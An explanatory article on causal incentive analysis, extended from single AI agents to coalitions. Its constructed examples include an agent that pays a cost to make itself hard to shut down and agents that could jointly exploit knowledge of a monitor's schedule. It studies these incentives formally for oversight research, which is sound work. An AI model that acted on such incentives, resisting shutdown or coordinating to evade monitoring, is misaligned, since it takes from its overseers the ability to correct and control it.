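# Causal incentive analysis for coalitions of AI agents

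## What does it mean for a single agent to have an incentive to know or control something?

Causal incentive analysis is a method for working out what a decision-maker could gain by knowing, responding to or controlling some part of its surroundings. The analyst draws a diagram of causes and effects, marks the decision and the goal on it, and uses the arrows to identify which incentives the situation could create. The method combines influence diagrams, which decision analysts use to lay out one person's choice under uncertainty, with computer scientist Judea Pearl's graphical theory of causation.

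Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that one can study an agent's incentives without fully understanding its internal workings, which is partly why AI safety researchers took up the method. If a system is good at pursuing its goal and the diagram of its situation is accurate, the diagram can show whether, for example, staying switched on would serve that goal. But an agent that is bad at pursuing its goal may miss an incentive it has, and a diagram with a missing arrow will give a wrong answer.

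Most of the published theory concerns single agents. But AI systems also work in groups, and a group might gain from controlling the people or mechanisms that oversee it even when no single member would. The single-agent theory does not settle whether this can happen, but any answer has to start from its four concepts: value of information, response incentive, value of control and instrumental control incentive. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, defines all four and shows how to test for each using only a causal influence diagram. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary of this research, describes the two "value" concepts as classical and the other two as new.

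### Diagrams, policies and interventions

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a cycle. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, the decision node represents the agent's choice, and utility nodes represent the quantities the agent maximises. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into the decision node, called an information link, means that the agent sees the value at the arrow's tail before it chooses.

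The diagram records only what influences what. To get numbers, the analyst needs a model, which gives every chance node and utility node a function. The function yields the node's value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and from a random disturbance of its own. The decision node has no such function in the model, because the agent supplies it. This is the agent's policy: a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent may observe. A model together with a policy determines the probability of every outcome, and therefore an expected utility. Write E(U | π) for the expected utility under policy π, and

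V(M) = max over π of E(U | π)

for the best expected utility that any policy attains in model M. Policies that attain it are optimal.

Take a constructed example, which comes from no published paper. An AI agent chooses between a = 0, getting on with its work, and a = 1, spending some effort on making itself hard to switch off. The shutdown variable S equals 1 if the system ends up off and 0 if it keeps running. The agent's utility is

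U = 1 − 0.2a + 10(1 − S),

so the effort costs 0.2 and staying on is worth 10. Shutdown has probability 0.5 if the agent gets on with its work and 0.1 if it makes the effort. The diagram has an arrow from a to S, an arrow from S to U, and a direct arrow from a to U for the cost. The agent observes nothing beforehand, so its policy is just a choice of a. With a = 0 it expects 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, and with a = 1 it expects 1 − 0.2 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.8. The optimal policy is a = 1, and V(M) = 9.8.

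An intervention replaces the function of a node in a model. The simplest kind fixes the node at a constant. A soft intervention gives the node a new function, which may still depend on the node's parents. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it, because influence runs only forward along the arrows. Wet ground is evidence of rain, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues remark, but wetting the ground doesn't cause rain.

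The definition of instrumental control also needs a nested counterfactual, which is one "what if" question inside another. Suppose that the random disturbance behind S is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that shutdown occurs when the number is below 0.5 (if a = 0) or below 0.1 (if a = 1). The agent chooses a = 1, the number is 0.3, and the system keeps running. If the agent had chosen a = 0, the same number would have led to shutdown. The inner question is what S would have been under the other choice, and the outer question is what utility would have been with that value of S. To answer the outer question, we return to the case where the agent chose a = 1 and change only S, to shutdown. The agent still loses 0.2 for its choice, but the system is off, so utility is 0.8 instead of 10.8. We write S(0) for the value S would have taken under a = 0, and more generally X(d) for the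 value a variable X would have taken under decision d.

### Value of information

A variable X has value of information if the agent can do better when it sees X before deciding:

V(M with the link X → D) > V(M without the link X → D),

where D is the decision. The difference between the two sides measures how much the observation is worth. The definition covers only variables that do not lie downstream of the decision, since an agent cannot see the consequences of a choice before making it.

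A second constructed example shows how large the value of information can be. A fair coin T lands 0 or 1. The agent picks a = 0 or a = 1, receives 10 if its pick matches the coin, and loses 0.2 if it picks 1. If it cannot see the coin, its best choice is a = 0, which yields 5 on average, compared with 4.8 for a = 1. If it sees the coin first, it always matches and receives 10 or 9.8, for an average of 9.9. The value of information of T is therefore 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. For a single agent, this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees.

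To find out from the diagram alone which observations could be worth something, the theory uses d-separation, a rule for telling whether one variable can carry information about another given what one already knows. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, state it in its standard form. Consider a path between two nodes, disregarding which way the arrows point, and the set of nodes whose values one already knows. The known set blocks the path if the path contains either of these:

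- a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle node B belongs to the known set;
- a collider A → B ← C where neither B nor any descendant of B belongs to the known set.

If the known set blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them, and learning about one gives no further information about the other. The collider clause is surprising because it means that knowing a common effect opens the path between its causes. Rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn, and if the sprinkler runs on a timer, the two are independent. But someone who sees that the lawn is wet and then learns that the sprinkler was off can conclude that it rained.

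An observation is requisite if it still has an unblocked path to some utility node downstream of the decision once the agent knows its own decision and everything else that it observes. Otherwise it is nonrequisite. In symbols, X is nonrequisite when

X ⊥ U(D) given D and the other parents of D,

where U(D) stands for the utility nodes that the decision can affect and ⊥ for d-separation. The criterion in *Agent Incentives* is then short: a diagram admits value of information for X if and only if X is a requisite observation after one adds the link X → D.

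Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. The forecast is requisite because a path runs from it back to the weather and on to the greenness of the grass, and nothing else Mr Jones knows blocks that path. The newspaper is nonrequisite. One path runs from it through the watering decision to the grass, and conditioning on the decision blocks it. Another runs from the newspaper to the decision, back to the forecast, back to the weather and then to the grass. The decision is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path there. But the forecast is the middle of a chain on the same path, and Mr Jones knows the forecast, so the path is still blocked. If he had not seen the forecast, there would be no information link from it to his decision, and this path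 would not exist.

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. The four criteria are sound and complete, meaning that if a criterion fails, no model with that diagram has the incentive, and if it holds, at least one does. So a diagram can rule an incentive out, but it can't show that one is present, only that it is possible. Whether a particular model has the incentive depends on its parameters.

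### Response incentives

An agent that gains from an observation will let its decision depend on it, and the response incentive captures that dependence. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision, for some outcome of the random disturbances. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call such an intervention post-policy, meaning that the agent's policy stays fixed and the decision can change only because the policy receives a different input.

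In the coin example, the only optimal policy for an agent that sees T is to match the coin, so turning the coin over changes its decision and T has a response incentive. If the agent cannot see T, its decision cannot respond to the coin, so T has value of information but no response incentive. T can also have a response incentive without value of information. This happens when the agent sees a perfectly accurate report of the coin instead of the coin itself, because its decision responds to T through the report and seeing T as well would gain it nothing.

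The diagram test uses the minimal reduction of the diagram, which is the diagram with every information link from a nonrequisite observation deleted. In Mr Jones's case, this removes the link from the newspaper but keeps the one from the forecast. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision. Without the deletion, the newspaper would meet this condition, because an arrow runs from it to the watering decision. Yet there is no response incentive on it, since the definition requires every optimal policy to respond, and some optimal policy ignores the newspaper. This holds even if watering makes no difference to Mr Jones, in which case a policy that waters only on newspaper days can also be optimal.

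People who oversee AI systems often hope to find this incentive. An operator who sends a shutdown command wants the system's decision to depend on that command. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the test can only distinguish some response from none. An agent that complies with the command and an agent that hides when it receives the command both respond to it.

### Value of control

Now suppose that someone could set how a variable behaves. The variable X has positive value of control if

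max over π and g of E(U | π, g) > max over π of E(U | π),

where g is a soft intervention on X: any new function that takes the same inputs as the old one. The agent chooses its policy afresh alongside g. As with information, the difference between the sides gives the size. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes an older description of this quantity, from the decision analysts Shachter and Heckerman, as the most that one should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable.

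In the shutdown example, the wizard would set S = 0. The agent would then have no reason to make an effort, so it would choose a = 0 and receive 1 + 10 = 11. Its best value without help is 9.8, so the value of control of S is 1.2. Of this, 1.0 comes from removing the remaining 0.1 chance of shutdown, and 0.2 comes from not making the effort.

A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no means of controlling it, because the definition adds that power to the model from outside, as the wizard does, and measures what it would be worth. The model needs no arrow from the agent's decision to the variable. Mr Jones would be glad to control the weather, though nothing he does in his garden affects it. Likewise, the agent that cannot see the coin has no influence over it but would gain 5 from being able to set it, since it could fix T = 0, choose a = 0 and collect 10 instead of 5.

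Allowing g to be a function, not just a constant, matters for variables that carry information. Suppose the agent sees a report of the coin that is right 80% of the time. Following the report earns it 7.9 on average. Fixing the report at a constant would make it useless and bring the agent back down to 5, whereas making the report copy the coin exactly would raise the average to 9.9. The value of control of the report is therefore 2, even though the agent would gain nothing by fixing it at any constant. The 2019 paper draws the same contrast for variables that matter only because they inform a decision. In oversight, for example, an agent may gain nothing by fixing a monitoring log at any value, but gain a good deal by deciding how the log depends on events.

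A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. In the original diagram, a directed path runs from Mr Jones's newspaper through his decision to the grass, but the minimal reduction deletes a link on that path.

### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control covers a great deal that an agent will never touch. To ask what an agent might actually go after, one has to bring in what it can influence, and simply handing the agent the variable would lead back to the wizard. *Agent Incentives* solves this with the nested counterfactual. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given that the agent has observed o, if for every optimal policy π

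E(U with X(d) in place of X | π, o) ≠ E(U | π, o).

A companion paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), states explicitly that the inequality must hold for some alternative decision d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

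In the shutdown example the optimal policy is a = 1, with an expected utility of 9.8. If the agent still loses 0.2 for choosing a = 1, but S is replaced by S(0), the value it would have taken under a = 0, the probability of shutdown is 0.5 and the expected utility is 1 − 0.2 + 5 = 5.8. Since 5.8 differs from 9.8, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on S. The difference comes from the 40% of cases where the disturbance to S, a random number, falls between 0.1 and 0.5. In those cases the agent's effort prevents a shutdown that would otherwise have happened, which adds 10 to its utility.

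The diagram test for an instrumental control incentive requires no minimal reduction. A diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The coin diagram has no arrow from a to T, so the agent cannot have this incentive on the coin, whatever the probabilities and utilities. The shutdown diagram does admit the incentive, because it has the path a → S → U. But if the probability of shutdown were 0.5 with or without the agent's effort, the agent would have no such incentive, even though the path would still be in the diagram.

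The test is easy to apply to long diagrams, which makes it useful for comparing training methods. *MONA* (2025) applies it to a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which an agent optimises one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval for anything further ahead. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on the state its action produces, every later state and all the rewards along the way. The MONA agent has a control incentive only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, because the directed paths in its diagram stop earlier. The proof consists of checking which directed paths exist. The result is about the diagrams, so it holds for a trained system only to the extent that training produces the agent the diagram describes.

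An agent can have an instrumental control incentive without acting on it. If the effort in the shutdown example reduced utility by 5 instead of 0.2, a = 1 would yield 1 − 5 + 9 = 5 and a = 0 would yield 6, so the optimal policy would be to leave the off switch alone. The incentive would still be present, because utility would rise from 6 to 10 if S took the value it would have had under a = 1 without the agent making the effort. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from influence over a variable, from intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention an alternative test, due to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that is closer to intention. Under this test, the incentive is present if the agent would act differently were its decision to have no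 effect on the variable. When the effort reduces utility by 0.2, the agent would act differently, because it would have no reason to make an effort that achieved nothing. When the effort reduces utility by 5, it would choose a = 0 either way. The two tests therefore disagree about this last case, even though they lead to the same condition on the diagram.

An instrumental control incentive does not guarantee a positive value of control either. If a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X, it also admits a positive value of control, because a path from the decision through X to utility contains a path from X to utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call the incentive a refinement of value of control in this sense. But suppose the effort takes away no utility and reduces the chance of shutdown to zero. The agent then attains 11 by itself, and further control of S would add nothing,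 so the value of control of S is 0. The instrumental control incentive is as strong as before, because the agent would fall from 11 to 6 if S(0) replaced S. Value of control measures only the control that an agent still lacks. When the concern is shutdown, a low value may therefore mean either that the agent has no interest in the switch or that it already controls it.

The two constructed examples, with their original numbers, come out as follows.

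| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown S | not defined (S follows the decision) | no | 1.2 | yes |
| Coin T, agent does not see it | 4.9 | no | 5 | no |
| Coin T, agent sees it first | 4.9 | yes | 0.1 | no |

In general, an agent responds, roughly, to what comes before its decision and influences what comes after. In a small sequential problem analyzed in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, the state before the action has every incentive except instrumental control, while the state after the action and its reward have only value of control and instrumental control.

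### When other agents are present

The analysis so far treats the rest of the world as a set of fixed mechanisms, but other agents have goals too and choose their policies based on what everyone else does. A causal game handles this by letting several agents share one diagram, each with its own decision and utility nodes. Hammond, Fox and colleagues built the framework by adding causal meaning to Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, which had been used mainly to represent and solve games.

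*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the value of information to one agent depends on another agent's policy. A worker knows whether he is hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A hiring algorithm sees whether he has a degree but cannot see his temperament, and the company wants hard workers. If only hard workers go to university, the degree reveals the worker's temperament, so seeing the degree is valuable to the algorithm. If both types go, the degree reveals nothing about temperament and has no value of information. The diagram and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the worker's policy differs.

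To predict agents' policies, game theory starts with the best response. An agent's policy is a best response if, given the other agents' policies, no other policy would give it higher expected utility. A policy profile, which consists of one policy for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if every policy in it is a best response to the others, so no agent can increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

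Incentives to control things also depend on the equilibrium. Extend the shutdown example to two agents who share one off switch. Each has the old utility and loses 0.2 if it makes the effort itself. Shutdown has probability 0.5 if neither makes the effort and 0.1 if at least one does. If the second agent does nothing, the first is in its original situation, so it makes the effort, expects 9.8, and has an instrumental control incentive on S. If the second agent makes the effort, the first expects 10 if it does nothing and 9.8 if it joins in, and it has no incentive to control S because it can't affect it. It is a Nash equilibrium for either agent to make the effort while the other does nothing, so whether the first agent has an incentive to control shutdown depends on which equilibrium the agents are in. Hammond and colleagues deal with this by asking about all equilibria, for instance whether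 fixing a variable would raise an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

Other agents may also adjust to the hypothetical change in an incentive definition. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes pre-policy interventions, to which agents can adapt, from interventions that come after they have settled their policies. In the single-agent definitions, the agent can choose a new policy for value of information and value of control, but not for response incentives. With several agents, a definition must also specify which of them adapt, and this choice can reverse a conclusion about whether information helps. More information never hurts a lone agent, but Everitt and colleagues note that it can lower an agent's expected utility in a game, for example when an adversary learns that the agent is better informed and becomes more cautious.

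Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-agent tests to settings with several agents. The first holds every policy but one fixed, which is simple but often unrealistic. The second treats several decisions as one large decision. They consider this legitimate only when all the decisions belong to one agent, so an analysis of coalitions would have to justify this step. Applying the single-agent test regardless can be misleading. Their example is actor-critic learning, in which one component (the actor) picks actions to earn a high score from another (the critic), while the critic learns to make its scores predict the real reward. The actor's utility is just the score, so no directed path leads from its action through the state of the world to its utility. By the single-agent criterion, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet it behaves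 as if it were trying to control the state and collect reward, because the critic has adapted its scores to what the state brings. Everitt and colleagues consider the single-decision criterion safe to use when nothing else, including another agent's policy, adapts to the intervention.

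## What must be assumed before a coalition can be said to have an incentive?

An analyst who treats several agents' decisions as one large decision must specify what the group is trying to achieve, what each member knows when it acts, and how everyone outside the group behaves. A causal diagram does not specify any of these, and different assumptions can create an incentive or remove it.

A coalition is a set of agents that choose their policies together. Game theorists have long studied which coalitions form and what they can obtain, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that this work does not address whether a coalition counts as a single agent. Whether the members would keep to a joint plan is a further question.

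### What the coalition wants

Even in the easiest case, where a coalition's members have a common utility and so want exactly the same thing, they may fail to act as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if both choose 1, both receive 1 if both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. If each takes the other's choice as given, they can get stuck choosing 0, because switching alone would lower the payoff from 1 to nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, and so would the pair if each expected the other to respond to its choice. Speaking of a coalition's best policy therefore assumes that its members coordinate as well as share a goal.

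When members want different things, the analyst needs a rule for combining their goals. The usual rule is to add up their utilities, but maximizing the total can leave a member worse off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example in which two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, with a utility of 6, and a seafront road, with a utility of 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's utility by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. If each car maximizes its own utility, both take the motorway and get 3 each, since a car that switched would get only 2. If they split up, the total rises from 6 to 8, but the car on the seafront gets 2 instead of 3.

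A coalition that maximises the sum of its members' utilities would send only one of the two cars on the motorway, but a coalition that accepts only Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and no one worse off, would reject that plan. If agents can transfer utility, the car on the motorway could get the other to agree by giving it at least 1 unit. The two could also toss a coin for the motorway, which would give each an expected utility of 4.

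The same disagreement can arise over an off switch. A constructed case starts with the shutdown example in which making the effort costs agent A 5, and adds an agent B that values staying on just as much but can do nothing about it. The effort lowers A's expected utility from 6 to 5 and raises B's from 6 to 10. The sum rises from 12 to 15, so a coalition that maximises the sum would make the effort. If B cannot compensate A, a coalition that allows only Pareto improvements would not make it.

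Adding utilities also assumes that they share a unit. An agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to a choice of zero and scale. If we divide all of B's utilities by 10, B's preferences stay the same, but its gain shrinks from 4 to 0.4. That no longer outweighs A's loss of 1, so the coalition's best policy is to leave the switch alone. A weighted sum makes the exchange rate explicit. With the original numbers, the coalition makes the effort if it values a unit of A's utility at less than four units of B's.

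Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that the utilities of artificial agents may not be comparable. Pareto improvements avoid this problem because they require no comparison between agents. Sourbut and colleagues also draw on older theorems showing that, roughly, any outcome that cannot be Pareto-improved maximises some weighted sum of utilities. On this view, the weights describe how a group trades one member's gains against another's. They could come from the instructions of the people the agents work for, or from the rate at which the agents exchange goods. Equal weights seem reasonable for copies of one system trained on the same reward, but they need to be justified for agents from different developers.

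A mechanism can sometimes make a group pursue the sum of its members' utilities. Jørgensen and colleagues model countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. Under one voting scheme, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the scheme then picks the pollution level that maximises the sum of their utilities. A country with this scheme behaves exactly like a single agent whose utility is that sum. They call the scheme unrealistic, but it shows how elaborate a mechanism may be needed to make a group with conflicting interests maximise its total utility.

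The choice of weights can even remove an incentive. Suppose A receives 10 if the system stays on and B receives 10 if it is switched off, perhaps because B would take over the system's work. Each would gain from controlling the switch. Their unweighted sum is 10 either way, so the coalition would gain nothing from controlling it. If the coalition gives one agent slightly more weight, it prefers the outcome that rewards that agent.

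### What each member knows

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team decision theory for groups whose members share one goal but see different things and make different decisions. A team's policy gives each member a rule that can use only what that member observes or hears from the others, and the problem is to find the best combination of rules. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* describes a more general model, the Bayesian game, in which each agent has private information, called its type, and forms beliefs about the other agents' types from a shared probability distribution. A team is the special case in which everyone has the same utility.

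In a variant of the coin example, B sees the coin T but A makes the pick. As before, the payoff is 10 for a match, minus 0.2 for picking 1, and we treat it as the payoff of the whole coalition. If B can tell A what it saw, the joint value is 9.9, the same as for the single agent that saw the coin. If B cannot tell A, the joint value is 5, the same as for an agent that never sees the coin. B's knowledge therefore adds 4.9 to the joint value if B can tell A and nothing otherwise. The coin could stand for whether a monitor will check the system's work today, with one agent able to see the monitor's schedule and another able to act on it.

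Pooled information means every member can use whatever any member has observed in time for its decision. In the diagram, the analyst adds an information link from each member's observations to every other member's decision, except where the observation lies downstream of that decision. With separate information, the analyst keeps only the original links and any messages the members can send.

Many real groups fall somewhere in between. If B's report to A is right only 80% of the time, the joint value is 7.9, as it was for a single agent with such a report. If the report is perfect but each message reduces the joint value by 1, reporting every time yields 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. The pair can do better if B sends a message only when the coin shows 1 and A treats silence as a 0. B then sends a message half the time, and the value is 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4. But this works only if both follow the same convention.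 If A ignores messages and B never sends any, neither can raise the value by changing its own rule alone, and it stays at 5. Team theorists call this person-by-person optimality and distinguish it from the best combination of rules. The two agents in the earlier example could get stuck at 0 for the same reason.

As with a single agent, extra information can never lower the best value a coalition can attain, provided outsiders' policies do not change. Pooling can, however, lower the value of a particular observation. Suppose B sees the coin. Letting A see it too is worth 4.9 if they have separate information and no messages, but 0 if their information is pooled, because A already has access to what B saw. An analyst who assumes pooling may therefore overestimate what a group can achieve and underestimate how much it would gain from a new source of information or a new channel.

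### What outsiders do

The simplest approach is to hold outsiders' policies fixed, but the analyst must still choose which policies to fix. In the earlier example of two agents with one off switch, the first has no incentive to control shutdown if the second is already trying to control it. Similarly, whether a coalition has an incentive may depend on what a third agent is doing.

Fixing an agent's policy is also different from fixing its action. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a car with a distracted human driver, an obstacle detector and an automatic driving assistant. There is an obstacle ahead. The detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. If the detector had sent no signal, the assistant would have followed its policy and kept driving, and the car would have crashed. The detector makes this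 difference because the assistant's policy stays the same while its action changes. If the analyst had fixed the action at "brake", the detector would have had no influence on the outcome.

The second approach lets outsiders respond, as an overseer who adapts to the coalition would. This requires assumptions about what outsiders want and how they decide. Hammond and colleagues note that modelling such responses in a causal game requires assuming some principle by which agents make decisions, such as playing best responses. The coalition's members also need beliefs about outsiders. In Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of an agent who expects others to respond, the agent has a list of which parts of its surroundings are agents and what utility it believes each of them has.

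The third approach assumes that outsiders do whatever is worst for the coalition. We can compare all three approaches by replacing the coin in the earlier example with the choice of an outsider, C, who picks 0 or 1. The coalition again receives 10 for a match and loses 0.2 if it picks 1. If the coalition could set C's choice, it would get 10, so the value of control over C's choice is 10 minus what the coalition can get without that control.

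| Assumption about C | Coalition's best value | Value of control over C's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always picks 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed: picks at random, unseen | 5 | 5 |
| Responds: sees the coalition's pick and wants to match it | 10 | 0 |
| Does its worst: knows the coalition's policy but not the result of any randomising | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In the last row, the coalition does best by picking each number half the time. It then expects 4.9 units whether C picks 1 (0.5 × 9.8) or 0 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2). The coalition would therefore sacrifice up to 5.1 units to control C if it assumed the worst about C's choice, and nothing if it could count on C to pick 0.

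The game theorist Robert Aumann distinguished two ways in which a coalition might secure a result against hostile outsiders. In the alpha sense, it has one joint policy that secures the result whatever the outsiders do. In the beta sense, it has a joint policy that secures the result against each thing the outsiders might do, but it may need a different policy each time. Suppose that nobody can randomise. In the alpha sense, the coalition can secure only 0, because the outsider can pick 1 if it picks 0, and 0 if it picks 1. In the beta sense, it can secure 9.8, because it can match either choice. If both sides can randomise, both senses give 4.9. The two senses always agree in finite games when both sides can randomise, the coalition has a single summed utility and its members can randomise together. When a coalition has to secure a separate amount for each member, the two senses can differ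 even with randomising.

Marc Pauly's coalition logic applies the alpha idea to outcomes instead of payoffs. Its basic formula, [C]φ, means that coalition C has a joint action that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. In the car example, the detector cannot force a collision, because the driver or the assistant could still brake. The driver and the assistant can force one together, because the car hits the obstacle whenever both keep driving. Adding members to a coalition never reduces its power in this logic, but it can remove an incentive. The two agents with opposite interests in shutdown each have an incentive alone, but the pair has none if its payoff is the unweighted sum of theirs.

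The worst-case assumption can make a coalition look safer than it is. It counts only what the coalition could do against perfect opposition, and real outsiders may be inattentive. The detector can bring about a crash when the driver is distracted, even though it cannot force one when the driver brakes.

### Power, responsibility and cooperation

A group may be considered responsible for what it caused (the causal account) or for what it had a strategy to prevent (the strategic account). Kerkhove and colleagues connect these two accounts by holding outsiders fixed. They convert a causal model into a game in which agents move in causal order and each choice acts as an intervention on the model. They show that if a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome (the outcome would not have occurred had the group acted differently), the group had a strategy to avoid it while everyone else followed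 the causal model.

They also state the converse, but it needs a qualification because the definition of a cause they use excludes groups with superfluous members. For example, the detector and the assistant could together have produced a collision, but the detector could have done so alone, so the pair is not a cause of the absence of a collision. The two accounts therefore agree only about groups in which every member is needed.

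A group can be responsible for an outcome when no member is. In a constructed case, a system shuts down unless at least one of two agents makes an effort, and both do. Their joint effort is a but-for cause of the system staying on, but neither agent's effort is one by itself, because the other's would have sufficed. The approach covers only deterministic models without cycles, for one set of background conditions at a time. Some causes make a difference only when certain other facts stay as they actually were, and the result can be applied to these only if one already knows which facts to hold in place. The game also has no utilities, so it can show that a group could have changed an outcome but not that the group would have gained by doing so.

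Delegation games bring utilities in. Each human, called a principal, hands over all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then play a game on the principals' behalf. Sourbut and colleagues ask how well the principals fare and define four measures:

- Individual alignment measures how similar an agent's preferences are to those of its principal, after rescaling both utilities to make them comparable.
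- Individual capability measures how much of the utility within its reach an agent obtains, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to the preferences of an imaginary agent that cares only about their total welfare.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium towards the highest total welfare they could reach.

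For the two cars, total utility is 6 in the worst equilibrium and 8 in the best outcome. If each car responds perfectly to the other, they reach a total of at least 7 with a collective capability of 0.5, and 8 with a collective capability of 1. An analyst who assumes that a coalition maximises the sum of its members' utilities is therefore assuming perfect scores on both the individual and collective capability measures.

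A high score need not be good for anyone outside the group, because total welfare counts only the agents' own utilities. It may not even be best for the principals. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if every agent shares its principal's preferences and both kinds of capability are perfect, the outcome is Pareto efficient for the principals. But it may not maximize their total welfare if the agents' utilities give the principals different relative weights. The measures also do not identify which variable the agents gained by influencing, because a delegation game lists strategies and payoffs but has no causal diagram.

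Capability is hard to estimate from behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to infer in tests on 100 randomly generated games of various sizes. Their method for estimating capability requires observing the agents act both alone and together, because performance in one setting does not determine performance in the other. The same difficulty would arise in estimating how close a real group of AI agents comes to the ideal coalition.

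### The default

From here on, unless stated otherwise, a coalition maximises the unweighted sum of its members' utilities, its members pool their information, and outsiders keep their policies fixed. For a coalition C in model M, the best attainable value is

V(C, M) = max over π(C) of E(Σ U(i) | π(C), π(O)),

where the sum runs over the members i of C, π(C) is their joint policy, and π(O) contains the outsiders' policies. Each member's decision may depend on anything that any member has observed in time. This definition is a construction from the single-agent theory and causal games, not a published one.

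The default has the advantage of treating the coalition as a single decision-maker, so the single-agent concepts carry over with few changes. Everitt and colleagues accept combining several decisions only when they all belong to one agent, and the default stipulates that the coalition's decisions do. As long as outsiders' policies remain the same, the default gives an upper limit on what the coalition could obtain with less shared information or poorer coordination. If outsiders respond, the true value may be higher or lower than this limit.

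## How do the four incentive concepts extend to a coalition?

Each single-agent definition extends to a coalition by replacing the agent's policy with the coalition's joint policy and the agent's utility with the coalition's summed utility. The four resulting definitions are based on *Agent Incentives* and the theory of causal games, but do not themselves come from a published paper. U(C) denotes the summed utility of coalition C, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

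- X has value of information for C if V(C, M with X observed) > V(C, M with X unobserved). "Observed" means that an information link runs from X to every member's decision, except decisions that influence X.
- X has a response incentive for C if, under every optimal joint policy, some intervention on X would change at least one member's decision for some outcome of the random disturbances.
- X has positive value of control for C if max over π(C) and g of E(U(C) | π(C), π(O), g) > V(C, M), where g is a soft intervention on X.
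- C has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal joint policy π(C), there is an alternative joint policy π′ such that E(U(C) with X(π′) in place of X | π(C), π(O)) ≠ E(U(C) | π(C), π(O)). Here X(π′) is the value X would have taken under π′.

The single-agent version of the last definition compares X with its value under an alternative decision, given what the agent observed. Members of a coalition may decide at different times and see different things, so there is no single observation to condition on. The coalition version therefore uses an alternative policy instead. For a coalition of one agent, the two versions agree because the alternative policy can differ from the optimal policy for just one observation.

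### Information that only the pair can use

Suppose we divide the coin example between two agents. A picks 0 or 1 and loses 0.2 if it picks 1. B makes no decision but receives 10 if A's pick matches the coin T. Seeing the coin is worth nothing to A alone, because its best policy is to pick 0 either way. But the pair has the same utility as the single agent in the original example. Its expected utility is 5 if A picks without seeing the coin and 9.9 if A sees it, so T is worth 4.9 to the pair.

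In this case the diagram alone shows that the coin can be valuable to the pair but not to A alone. The coin T influences only B's utility, and its only path to A's utility is T → U(B) ← a → U(A). The collider at U(B) blocks this path, and so does A's knowledge of its own decision a, so no choice of numbers could make the coin valuable to A alone. When B's utility also counts, the arrow T → U(B) is an unblocked path.

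The same holds for response incentives. If A sees the coin, the pair's only optimal policy is for A to match it, so the pair has a response incentive on T. On its own, A always picks 0, so it has no such incentive. If the coin again stands for a monitor's schedule, an analyst who examined only A would find no reason to hide the schedule from A.

A coalition can also have a response incentive that belongs to no particular member. Suppose A and B both see a coin and each chooses 0 or 1. If the coin shows 1, they receive 10 when exactly one of them chooses 1, and if it shows 0, they receive 10 when their choices agree. A can copy the coin while B always chooses 0, or B can copy it while A always chooses 0. Every optimal joint policy responds to the coin, but neither agent responds under all of them. An overseer who sends an instruction to such a group can expect the group to respond but cannot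 tell which agent will do so.

### Control that a member already wants

In the divided coin example, B would gain from setting the coin even without forming a coalition with A. If A keeps picking 0, B expects 5, but it would get 10 if it could fix T = 0. The value of control of T is therefore 5 for B alone. It is also 5 for the pair if A cannot see the coin.

| | A alone | B alone, while A picks 0 | The pair |
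|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information of T | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Response incentive on T, if A sees it | no | no | yes |
| Value of control of T, if A does not see it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of control of T, if A sees it | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |

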